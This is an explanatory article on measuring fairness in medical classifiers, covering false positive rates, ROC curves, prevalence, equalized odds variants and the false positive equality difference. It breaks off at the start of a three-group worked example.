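# Equalized Odds and False Positive Equality Difference as Fairness Measures for Medical Classifiers

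## How a medical classifier produces false positives

A medical classifier is a computer model that flags some patients as probably having a condition and leaves the rest unflagged. Developers have built classifiers that warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), screen photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and read chest X-rays. All of them make mistakes, including false positives, in which the classifier flags a healthy person. A classifier may flag healthy women more often than healthy men, or healthy Black patients more often than healthy white ones. Equalized odds and false positive equality difference are two ways to measure such a gap. Both use error rates, which are calculated by counting patients.

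### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers compute a score first, and somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the classifier flags the patient. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product in use at hundreds of American hospitals, computes a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version at four US health systems and worked out which threshold would catch 60% of the sepsis cases at each. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those thresholds a score of 20 triggers an alert in Michigan and nothing at Emory, though the product is the same. (Each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients.)

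Hospitals cannot always choose a classifier's threshold. DAIRET, an Italian program, checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the retinal damage that diabetes causes. Its manufacturer fixes the threshold, and the program returns only "suspected" or "not suspected". Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, compared that output with an ophthalmologist's reading of the same photographs for 1,051 patients at a hospital in Lodi.

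The ophthalmologist's reading is a recorded diagnosis, the label that researchers treat as the truth when they count errors, but it may be wrong. For sepsis, Wong and colleagues used a rule that required the medical record to show signs of organ dysfunction around the time clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Under that rule, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated counts as not having sepsis, so an alert for that patient counts as a false positive.

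### The four counts

A classifier either flags a patient or doesn't, and the patient is either ill or healthy according to the recorded diagnosis, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, in a group of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, the classifier might flag 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

| | Ill (100) | Healthy (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (170) | 80 true positives | 90 false positives |
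| Not flagged (830) | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity, is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill patients whom it misses: 20 of 100, or 20%. It always equals one minus the TPR.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. Medical papers more often give specificity, which is one minus the FPR and here comes to 90%.
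- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill: 80 of 170, or 47%.

Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition, here 10%. The list omits overall accuracy because a useless classifier can score higher on it than this one. This classifier is correct for 890 of the 1,000 patients, while one that never flagged anybody would be correct for 900.

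Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more people, say 90 of the ill and 180 of the healthy. The TPR rises to 90%, the FPR doubles to 20%, and the PPV falls to 33%. The classifier finds ten more ill patients but also raises 90 more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on what a missed case and a false alarm each do to a patient, which these counts don't measure.

When a condition is rare, lowering a classifier's threshold to find more cases can make most of its flags false. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* (Harrabi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads angiograms, X-ray films of the heart's arteries. At the threshold in use, it found 51% of the severe narrowings in the left main artery, and 68% of its flags there were correct. At a lower threshold, it found 87% of the narrowings, but only 32% of its flags were correct,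 so about two in three were false.

### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives an FPR and a TPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. The two thresholds in the example are the points (10%, 80%) and (20%, 90%). The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nobody, and ends in the top right, where it flags everybody. If the scores carry no information about illness, the curve is the straight diagonal between those corners. DAIRET has only a single point because its threshold is fixed and its score isn't visible.

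Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, abbreviated AUC or AUROC. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It describes the scores across all thresholds, but a hospital uses only one threshold.

Formulas for choosing a threshold can give different answers. Youden's index is the TPR minus the FPR. In the example it is 70 percentage points at both thresholds, so it provides no reason to prefer either, even though the lower one produces twice as many false positives. The F1 score, which combines the TPR with the PPV, is better at the higher threshold (0.59 versus 0.49). In *Beyond accuracy*, Habibzadeh (2026) makes a similar criticism of Youden's index, using two invented tests with the same index value. In a population of 1,000 with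 200 ill, one test makes 170 errors, nearly all of them false positives, and the other makes 80, split evenly between false positives and false negatives.

### Two questions that sound alike

The FPR is the share of healthy people whom the classifier flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who are healthy, which statisticians call the false discovery rate and which equals one minus the PPV. In the example, the classifier flags 90 healthy patients. Dividing 90 by the 900 healthy patients gives an FPR of 10%, while dividing it by the 170 flagged patients gives a false discovery rate of 53%. A false positive rate of 10% therefore does not mean that nine in ten alerts are right.

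Doctors often misjudge how likely a patient with a positive result is to be ill. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) asked 30 physicians to estimate this probability in eight problems that stated the test's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the disease. Between 57% and 93% of the physicians got it wrong, depending on the problem. The sample was small, and half the problems required an answer that matched the calculated value apart from rounding, so some of the wrong answers may have been near misses. But an older systematic review, *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, also found that health professionals estimated the probability of disease badly, usually too high, even though they could pick the right definitions from a list. They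 did better with counts of people than with percentages.

The false-positive rate is usually the number of false positives divided by the number of healthy people tested, and both equalized odds and false positive equality difference use this definition. Habibzadeh uses the same term for false positives divided by everyone tested. One of his invented tests flags 160 of 800 healthy people in a population of 1,000, and he gives its rate as 0.16, where the usual definition gives 0.20.

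### What prevalence changes

The two questions come apart further as a condition becomes rarer. Writing *p* for the prevalence,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Keep the TPR at 80% and the FPR at 10%, and change only how many of the 1,000 patients are ill:

| Prevalence | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
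| 1% | 8 | 99 | 10% | 7% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 10% | 77% |

In every row of the table, a healthy person has a one-in-ten chance of a false positive, but a flagged person is almost certainly healthy in the first row and probably ill in the last. Mammography falls near the top of the table. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives an example with a prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 9%, in which about 91% of the women with a positive mammogram have no cancer.

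Two hospitals can rank in opposite orders on FPR and PPV. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model had an FPR of 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet an alert was more likely to be correct in Oregon (a PPV of 26%, against 20% at MetroHealth), because sepsis was more than three times as common there (6.4% of hospital visits in the analysis, against 1.8%).

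Textbook accounts treat the TPR and FPR as fixed properties of a test that do not change with prevalence. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that this is a simplification, because it holds only if the disease alone affects the result. The retinal program in Lodi did not meet this condition. Some of its false positives came from ordinary reflections of light in healthy eyes, and these reflections occurred mostly in young patients. A clinic with younger patients should therefore expect a higher FPR from the same software, whatever the prevalence.

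The rates also depend on where researchers draw the line between ill and healthy. DAIRET flagged 271 people. If any retinopathy counts as illness, 110 of them were true positives, for a PPV of 41% and an FPR of 19%. If only disease serious enough to need a specialist counts, 25 were true positives, for a PPV of 9% and an FPR of 24%. PPV also depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that Epic's sepsis model has a PPV of 14.5% per hospital stay and about 4% per prediction.

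### When "positive" means healthy

"Positive" refers to whatever the classifier is trained to predict, which in research on chest X-rays is sometimes the absence of disease. The large public collections of chest X-rays include a "No Finding" label for images with none of the listed diseases. A classifier trained to predict that label gives a positive result when it classifies a patient as healthy, so a false positive is an ill patient classified as healthy.

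*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this reversal. Its underdiagnosis rate is the FPR for "No Finding", the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy. Its overdiagnosis rate is the FNR for the same label, the share of healthy patients whom the model calls ill. Suppose the classifier in the 1,000-patient table makes the same judgments, but "healthy" is now the positive result. The 830 unflagged patients become the positives, and 20 of them are ill. The FPR is now 20 of the 100 ill patients, or 20%, which was the FNR before. The old FPR of 10% becomes the FNR.

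*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) switches measures according to the label for this reason. It compares FPRs between groups for "No Finding" and FNRs for three named conditions, including a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. Both rates measure how often the model labels ill patients as healthy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention. So a high FPR for Black patients means missed disease in one of these papers, but false alarms in a paper on sepsis alerts. The two problems call for opposite remedies, since lowering the threshold for flagging disease reduces missed disease but increases false alarms.

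Under this convention too, a group can have a higher FPR but a lower false discovery rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that, in their largest single collection, the model underdiagnosed patients under 20 more than older ones. But the false discovery rate, here the chance that a patient with a "No Finding" result is ill, tended to be lower for younger people because few of them were ill.

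### Counting errors by subgroup

The overall FPR is an average over all healthy patients, so it can be low even when the rate for a subgroup of them is high. Suppose the 900 healthy patients in the example belong to two subgroups, one of 600 and one of 300, and the classifier flags 30 patients in the first and 60 in the second. The overall FPR is still 10%, but it is 5% in the larger subgroup and 20% in the smaller one.

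In the Lodi data, the overall false positive rate among patients without retinopathy was 18.6%, but it was 16.0% for men and 23.1% for women. The rate was 46% for people with type 1 diabetes, the form that usually begins young. Only 77 patients had type 1 diabetes, so that estimate is uncertain (roughly 32% to 61%), but even the low end is well above the overall rate.

Equalized odds and false positive equality difference are both calculated from subgroup rates like these, which a subgroup AUC cannot replace. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model for fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They reported each subgroup's sepsis rate, typical scores and AUC, and saw no major disparity beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain. The AUC measures how well the scores separate ill from healthy patients within a subgroup, but none of the reported figures gives the share of healthy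 patients who set off an alert at the threshold a hospital uses. That share can differ widely between two subgroups with the same AUC.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review of 87 records on fairness in diagnostic AI, found that only 36% reported the decision threshold and explained how the researchers chose it. For the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a gap in FPR would shrink, grow or change direction at the threshold a clinic would use.

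## What equalized odds requires

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its TPR and FPR are each the same in every subgroup. Ill patients are then equally likely to be flagged whichever group they belong to, and so are healthy patients. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the condition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for decisions such as lending and hiring, and tested it on American credit scores. Medical researchers later adopted it.

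### The definition

Write *Y* for the recorded diagnosis (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), *Ŷ* for the classifier's output (1 for flagged, 0 for not flagged) and *A* for the patient's group. For every group *a*, equalized odds requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0$$

When *y* = 1, the left side is the group's TPR and the right side is the TPR for all patients. When *y* = 0, they are the FPRs. If every group matches the overall rate, all the groups match each other. This means *Ŷ* is independent of *A* given *Y*: among patients who are ill, the chance of being flagged doesn't depend on group, and the same is true among patients who are not ill. The classifier may still flag one group more often overall, but only because a larger share of its members are ill.

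Equalized odds can also be seen on an ROC plot. Each group has its own curve, and the threshold in use puts each group at one point on its curve. Equalized odds holds when all the groups are at the same point. Two groups can violate it even if their curves are identical. Suppose a classifier adds the same amount to the score of everyone in one group. The ranking of patients within that group doesn't change, so neither does its curve, but more of its healthy patients now cross the threshold.

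Equal accuracy isn't enough for equalized odds either. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill and 100 healthy patients. The classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% in the first group, and a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10% in the second. It is right for 80% of the patients in both groups, but it misses 10 ill patients and raises 30 false alarms in the first group, compared with 30 missed patients and 10 false alarms in the second.

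Anyone who knows each patient's group, recorded diagnosis and classifier output can check for equalized odds, so an outsider can test a commercial product without seeing how it works. But very different classifiers can produce the same statistics. Hardt and colleagues showed this by constructing two credit scores. One used group membership directly, which looks like profiling. The other used only income, which predicted repayment but differed between the groups. Both scores failed equalized odds, and no test based only on the score, the outcome and the group could distinguish them.

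### Why not equal flagging rates?

A simpler rule, called demographic parity or statistical parity, would be to flag the same share of every group. Hardt and colleagues rejected it partly because a classifier can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and badly in another. For example, a classifier that flagged the right 10% of men and a random 10% of women would pass. They noted that something similar can happen unintentionally when the training data include few people from one group.

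Another objection to requiring equal flagging rates is that it can rule out a perfect classifier. If 10% of men and 20% of women have a condition, a classifier that makes no mistakes flags 10% of men and 20% of women. To equalize those shares, it would have to miss ill women or flag healthy men. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group, however common the condition is.

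*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) made the same case for medicine, where prevalence often differs between groups. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, 2022) gave the extreme example of Turner syndrome, a chromosomal condition that occurs only in females, for which equal flagging rates would make no sense. However, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that recorded diagnoses can themselves reflect unequal access to care. Error rates calculated from those diagnoses then build in that inequality, and comparing flagging rates may be more informative.

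A useless classifier can satisfy equalized odds too. Flagging nobody gives every group a TPR and an FPR of 0%, flagging everybody gives 100% for both, and tossing a coin gives 50%. The condition concerns only whether groups are treated alike, and somebody still has to check that the classifier is any good. Hardt and colleagues argued that it nonetheless gives developers a reason to improve their models. A classifier that must perform equally for everyone can do no better than it does for the group it predicts worst, so the developer bears the cost of predicting badly for that group. (They also gave a procedure for adjusting a finished classifier until it meets the condition.)

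### Equal opportunity and predictive equality

Some researchers instead use equal opportunity, also from Hardt and colleagues, which requires equal TPRs but places no limit on the FPRs. The name fits lending, where a positive decision is good for the applicant and the rule protects people who would have repaid.

Equal FPRs alone are called predictive equality. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used this term for decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. Among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts should detain the same share of each race. The background was COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. In one Florida county, Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. (Predictive parity, despite the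 similar name, usually means equal PPVs.)

A medical flag can be good or bad for the patient. For someone who is ill it may lead to treatment, and for someone healthy it may lead to tests they didn't need. Pfohl and colleagues turned this into a small formula. Score a correct result as 1, and subtract a cost α₀ for a false positive and α₁ for a false negative. The average benefit in a group is then

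$$\text{healthy patients: } 1-\alpha_0 \times \text{FPR} \qquad \text{ill patients: } 1-\alpha_1 \times \text{FNR}$$

Equalized odds makes each of these averages the same in every group. This assumes that a given error harms everyone equally, and the authors admitted that their formula oversimplifies clinical decisions.

The formula also suggests when half of the condition is enough. A clinician would care mainly about equal opportunity if a missed case could be fatal and a false alarm does almost no harm, for example because it only leads a nurse to take a second look at a photograph. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, a chest imaging study from October 2025, compared TPRs between groups because missing a serious case could harm the patient. Predictive equality matters more if a flag leads straight to a biopsy, the disease grows slowly, and everyone will have another test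 next year.

False negatives and false positives often both matter. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, built models to predict which outpatients would stop taking medication for opioid addiction too early. A clinic could use the predictions to decide whom to call or offer extra support. If the TPR is lower in one group, a larger share of the patients who drop out in that group will do so without having been offered help. If the FPR is higher, a larger share of the patients who would have stayed in treatment will get monitoring they don't need, and staff may think worse of them. The study therefore compared both rates across groups.

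For the "No Finding" label on chest X-rays, a positive result means no disease was found, so equal opportunity compares false alarm rates across groups and predictive equality compares rates of missed disease. This is the reverse of what they compare when the positive label is a disease. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, so whether a classifier satisfies it does not depend on which outcome counts as positive.

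### From a condition to a number

Real classifiers almost never have exactly equal rates, so researchers measure how far apart the rates are. Suppose a classifier performs as follows in two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | B minus A | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 70% | −0.10 | 0.875 |
| FPR | 10% | 16% | +0.06 | 0.625 |

Group B does worse on both counts, since the classifier misses more of its ill patients and flags more of its healthy ones. There are at least four ways to reduce the table to one number:

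| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value if the rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds difference | the larger of 0.10 and 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gap | (0.10 + 0.06) ÷ 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Average odds difference (signed) | (−0.10 + 0.06) ÷ 2 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Equalized odds ratio | the smaller of 0.875 and 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |

The equalized odds difference depends only on the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. Group B's FPR could be anywhere from 0% to 20% and the result would still be 0.10. Someone who cares about false positives learns only that the FPR gap is at most 0.10.

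The signed average is the most misleading of the four. It is close to zero because the negative TPR gap and the positive FPR gap nearly cancel. If group B's FPR were 20%, the average would be exactly zero, even though the classifier would be worse for group B. The measure does respond when both rates are lower for one group. If group B had a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 4%, the average would be −0.08. But a classifier that is less accurate for one group tends to have a lower TPR and a higher FPR for that group, so the two gaps offset each other in the average.

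Ratios have a different weakness because they depend on which outcome counts as positive. If "positive" means healthy instead, the same results give TPRs of 90% and 84% and FPRs of 20% and 30%. The gaps are still 0.06 and 0.10, so the equalized odds difference doesn't change. But the ratio rises from 0.625 to 0.667, even though no patient's result has changed.

### One name, several numbers

Clinical papers use "equalized odds" for several of these calculations. Wang and colleagues used the larger of the two gaps, which is 0.10 for groups A and B. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, a February 2026 study of Parkinson's disease, averaged the absolute gaps, which gives 0.08. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (August 2026) and *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (April 2026) reported the two gaps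 separately, which gives 0.10 and 0.06. The accelerometry study used the FNR instead of the TPR, but this doesn't change the size of the gap.

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, reported an "equalized odds ratio" that leaves out false positives. It is the lowest group TPR divided by the highest, which is 0.875 for groups A and B. They used it to compare two models that predict whether diabetic patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Changes meant to reduce bias, including extra weight for underrepresented patients, lowered the ratio across racial groups from 0.444 to 0.291, and they concluded that equalized odds had not improved. But the lower ratio shows only that the TPRs were further apart, and the FPRs could have moved either way. Even the TPR result is uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide (0.222 to 0.685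 before the changes and 0.097 to 0.545 after). The paper separately defines an equalized odds difference that includes both rates.

The abbreviations are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues used the same formula and the same abbreviation, EOR, but called it the "equal opportunity ratio", which is a better description. They used EOD for the equalized odds difference, whereas the pneumonia study used it for the equal opportunity difference, the gap in TPR alone. Both differences are 0.10 for groups A and B. If group B's FPR were 30%, the equalized odds difference would be 0.20, but the equal opportunity difference would still be 0.10.

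Matos and colleagues reviewed 63 fairness measures for clinical prediction models and rated both equalized odds and the average odds difference "inadvisable". They argued that it isn't clear how to combine the two rates, and that the word "odds" is misleading. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and neither the TPR nor the FPR is calculated that way.) They accepted gaps in the TPR and FPR, with caution, if researchers report them together and can justify the threshold. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, instead recommended equalized odds as a practical way to find disparities in diagnostic AI. The objection about combining rates is a good argument against using a single number, but it has less force against the equalized odds condition itself, which a reader can check from a table of TPRs and FPRs by group. Papers should print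 that table whichever summary they choose.

### The 0.1 tolerance

Some studies treat a gap of up to 0.1 as acceptable. Bhanot and colleagues took this limit from AI Fairness 360, IBM's general-purpose software toolkit, where it applied to the equal opportunity difference and the signed average odds difference. They extended it by analogy to the larger of the two gaps. The pneumonia study also treated a TPR gap of more than 0.1 in either direction as a sign of bias.

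Whether a classifier passes can depend on the formula. For groups A and B, the signed average of −0.02 is well within the limit of 0.10, the mean absolute gap of 0.08 is also within it, and the equalized odds difference of 0.10 is exactly at it. If the TPR gap were one percentage point larger, the classifier would fail on the equalized odds difference but still pass on the other two measures.

A fixed tolerance is especially lax for false positives, because FPRs are often low. Suppose the FPR is 1% in one group and 3% in another. The difference is 0.02, well within the limit, but a healthy person in the second group is three times as likely to get a false alarm. FPRs of 41% and 43% also differ by 0.02, but healthy people in those two groups have almost the same risk of a false alarm. If no group's FPR is above 10%, the FPR gap can't exceed 0.1, however unevenly false alarms are distributed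 between groups.

Matos and colleagues similarly noted that a drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 may mean something quite different to a clinic than a drop from 0.70 to 0.60. But ratios can exaggerate tiny differences. FPRs of 0.01% and 0.03% also have a ratio of one to three, but the gap is only 20 false alarms per 100,000 healthy people. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An also warned that ratios become unstable when a small group contains few cases. It is safer to report the rates themselves and judge what gap is tolerable by what happens to patients after they are flagged.

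### More than two groups

With three or more groups, the usual approach is to subtract the lowest rate from the highest, separately for the TPR and the FPR, and keep the larger result. Adding a group C with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 22% leaves the TPR gap at 0.10, between A and B, but widens the FPR gap to 0.12, between A and C, so the equalized odds difference rises to 0.12.

Adding a group can raise this number but never lower it, and the same goes for splitting a group into smaller ones. A study with five racial categories will therefore tend to report a larger difference than a study with two, even for the same classifier. Wang and colleagues compared only Black and white patients by race because many of the other seven categories in their data were small. Groups in the middle don't affect the result at all. Group B's FPR could be anything between 10% and 22% without changing the FPR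 gap. (False positive equality difference, by contrast, adds up a gap for every group.)

Checking one attribute at a time can also miss differences between subgroups. Suppose the FPR is 20% for Black women and white men and 10% for Black men and white women, with equal numbers of healthy people in all four groups. The FPR is then 15% for each race and 15% for each sex, so both comparisons show equality. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by treating every combination of attributes as a separate group, although some of those groups may be too small to give reliable rates.

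### More than two diagnoses

Many classifiers choose among several diagnoses, or grade a disease as absent, mild or severe. The original definition already covers them. Among patients with any given true diagnosis, the classifier must give each possible answer equally often in every group. For true diagnosis *j* and predicted diagnosis *k*,

$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=j,\, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=j) \quad \text{for all } j, k \text{ and } a$$

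Grazioso and colleagues measured departures from this requirement as the largest gap between any two groups for any pair of *j* and *k*. With only two outcomes, this measure is the ordinary equalized odds difference.

With more than two diagnoses, TPR and FPR no longer distinguish all the kinds of error, so diagonal and off-diagonal equality replace the two halves of equalized odds. Diagonal equality requires the classifier to recognize each diagnosis equally often in every group. Off-diagonal equality requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in every group. Suppose a classifier sorts skin lesions into harmless, precancerous and cancerous, and correctly identifies 80% of harmless lesions in both of two groups. It calls 15% of them precancerous and 5% cancerous in the first group, and 5% precancerous and 15% cancerous in the second. Diagonal equality holds for harmless lesions, but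 off-diagonal equality fails, because patients with these lesions are three times as likely to be wrongly told they have cancer in the second group.

A common shortcut is to merge the diagnoses into two classes and use the ordinary measures. In the skin example, merging "precancerous" and "cancerous" into "abnormal" gives both groups an FPR of 20%, and the gap disappears. Grazioso and colleagues tested the effect of merging on census data rather than medical data. They trained a classifier to sort people into three classes by income and education, and compared men with women. The full three-class measure gave a gap of 0.33. Setting each class in turn against the other two gave gaps of 0.09, 0.33 and 0.18, so only the split that isolated the worst disparity matched the full measure.

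In a second dataset, the classifier predicted whether university students would drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, and the groups combined gender with international status. The full gap was 0.61, but the three splits understated it at 0.43, 0.45 and 0.40.

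## How equality differences are summed and what the sum weights

False positive equality difference (FPED) is the sum of the gaps between each subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate. Researchers first used it on online comments, and some of its odd behavior on medical data comes from that change of setting.

### A classifier for toxic comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to flag toxic comments, meaning comments rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labeled toxic or not. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because the classifier had learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. The word appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but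 only 0.5% of all comments.

To measure the problem, the researchers needed sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. They wrote harmless templates ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and toxic ones ("I hate all ___"), and filled the blanks with identity terms from a list of 51. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, with every term equally represented. A false positive was a harmless sentence that the classifier flagged. For each term *t* in the list *T*, they compared the error rates on sentences containing that term with the rates on the whole test set:

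$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t| \qquad \text{FNED} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_t|$$

FNED is the false negative equality difference. In a medical version, *t* is a group of patients instead of a word. Both sums are zero when every group has the same error rates. This is the equalized odds condition, an idea the researchers credited to Hardt and colleagues.

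They then tried to fix the classifier by training it on more harmless examples. One version had 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they used the terms that were overrepresented in toxic comments. A control version had 4,620 extra passages chosen at random. They trained each version ten times and set each model's threshold where its FPR equaled its FNR on ordinary comments.

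| | Original | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The chosen passages cut FPED by 29% and FNED by 16%. The random ones didn't help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the number added. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after).

The published FPED figures must pool the ten training runs, because a single run over 51 terms can't produce a sum as large as 74. Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so the sum for one run can't exceed 51. If the terms are equally common, the maximum is about 25.5, which occurs when the classifier flags every harmless sentence for half of the terms and none for the other half. If the published figures are simple totals over the ten runs, the average term's FPR was about 15 percentage points away from the overall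 rate in the original model and about 10 points away after the fix. The published 74.13 therefore isn't comparable with the FPED of a single medical classifier.

Dixon and colleagues also distinguished bias in a model from unfairness in its use. A classifier that too often flags harmless comments containing the word "gay" has the same FPED whether a website deletes flagged comments or has moderators review them first and publish the harmless ones. Deletion makes it harder to discuss gay life on the site, while early review makes the harmless flagged comments appear sooner than others.

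### Adoption for clinical text

*SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to clinical text. It presents a software toolkit for checking synthetic text, which a language model writes to imitate confidential documents such as hospital notes. Developers can train a classifier on synthetic notes without seeing real patients' records, but the classifier may then work less well for some groups. *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), which studied hospital notes and other sensitive text, had already found that simpler evaluations missed such problems.

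The toolkit computes both the equalized odds difference and FPED. Its reason for including FPED is that a false positive diagnosis can burden a patient with unnecessary treatment or exams. That is a good reason to compare FPRs between groups, but it doesn't explain why anyone should add up the distances from the overall rate instead of, say, reporting the largest gap. (The toolkit's own demonstration on hospital notes reports FNED and the equalized odds difference, and leaves FPED out.)

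SynthTextEval also defines equality differences for true positive and true negative rates, but these always equal FNED and FPED, respectively. The true negative rate is one minus the FPR, both in each group and overall, so each group's distance from the overall rate, and therefore the sum, is the same for both. For example, if a group's FPR is 16% and the overall FPR is 10%, the true negative rates are 84% and 90%, and the distance is 6 points either way. The same holds for true positive and false negative rates.

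### How group size enters the sum

The overall FPR is an average of the group rates, weighted by the number of healthy patients in each group. If group *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* of the *n* healthy patients,

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \text{FPR}_g$$

In the toxic-comment test every term had equal weight, so the overall rate was a plain average. In hospital data one group is often much larger than the rest, and the overall rate is close to that group's own rate. The large group is then compared mostly with itself. A little algebra gives the exact effect:

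$$|\text{FPR}_g - \text{FPR}| = \left(1 - \frac{n_g}{n}\right) |\text{FPR}_g - \text{FPR}_{\text{others}}|$$

Here FPR<sub>others</sub> is the rate among healthy patients outside the group. A group with 80% of the healthy patients adds 20% of the gap between its rate and FPR<sub>others</sub> to the sum, while a group with 5% of them adds 95% of its gap. FPED therefore gives more weight to small groups. This can be useful because a small group barely affects the overall error rate, so a developer who watches only that rate could overlook the group. The drawback is that small groups also have the least certain rates.

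With two groups, the weights don't affect FPED. Each group's gap from "everyone else" is the gap between the two groups, and the weights add up to 1, so FPED equals the difference between the two FPRs. If the FPR is 10% for men and 16% for women, FPED is 0.06 whether women are half of the healthy patients or 1% of them.

With more groups the result is no longer fixed by the largest gap, but it has limits. Call the difference between the highest and lowest group rates *D*. The overall rate lies somewhere between those two, so their distances from it add up to exactly *D*. Every other group's rate lies between them as well, and its distance from the overall rate is at most *D*. For *k* groups,

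$$D \le \text{FPED} \le (k-1)\,D$$

FPED equals *D* when every group except those with the highest and lowest FPR has exactly the overall rate. It approaches the upper limit when one group has nearly all the healthy patients and an FPR at one extreme, and all the other groups have an FPR at the opposite extreme. For five racial categories with a largest gap of 0.10, FPED could be anything from 0.10 to almost 0.40.

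The lower limit partly answers a criticism of measures that start from an average. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, built a model that detects which demographic groups an online post is about. They warned that deviations from an average can hide a large difference between two minority groups if their combined error matches the majority's. Such a difference always makes FPED greater than zero. Suppose the FPR is 10% in the majority and 5% and 15% in two minorities of equal size. The overall rate is 10%, and FPED is 0.10, the full gap between the minorities. But the criticism still holds in part, because a reader who sees only "0.10" can't tell which groups are far apart. Gupta and colleagues instead compared every pair of groups, which takes 21 comparisons for seven groups, and penalized the differences while training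 their model.

### A worked example with three groups

Suppose a classifier screens a population with 10,000 healthy patients in three groups:

| Group | Healthy patients | FPR | False positives | Distance from overall FPR |
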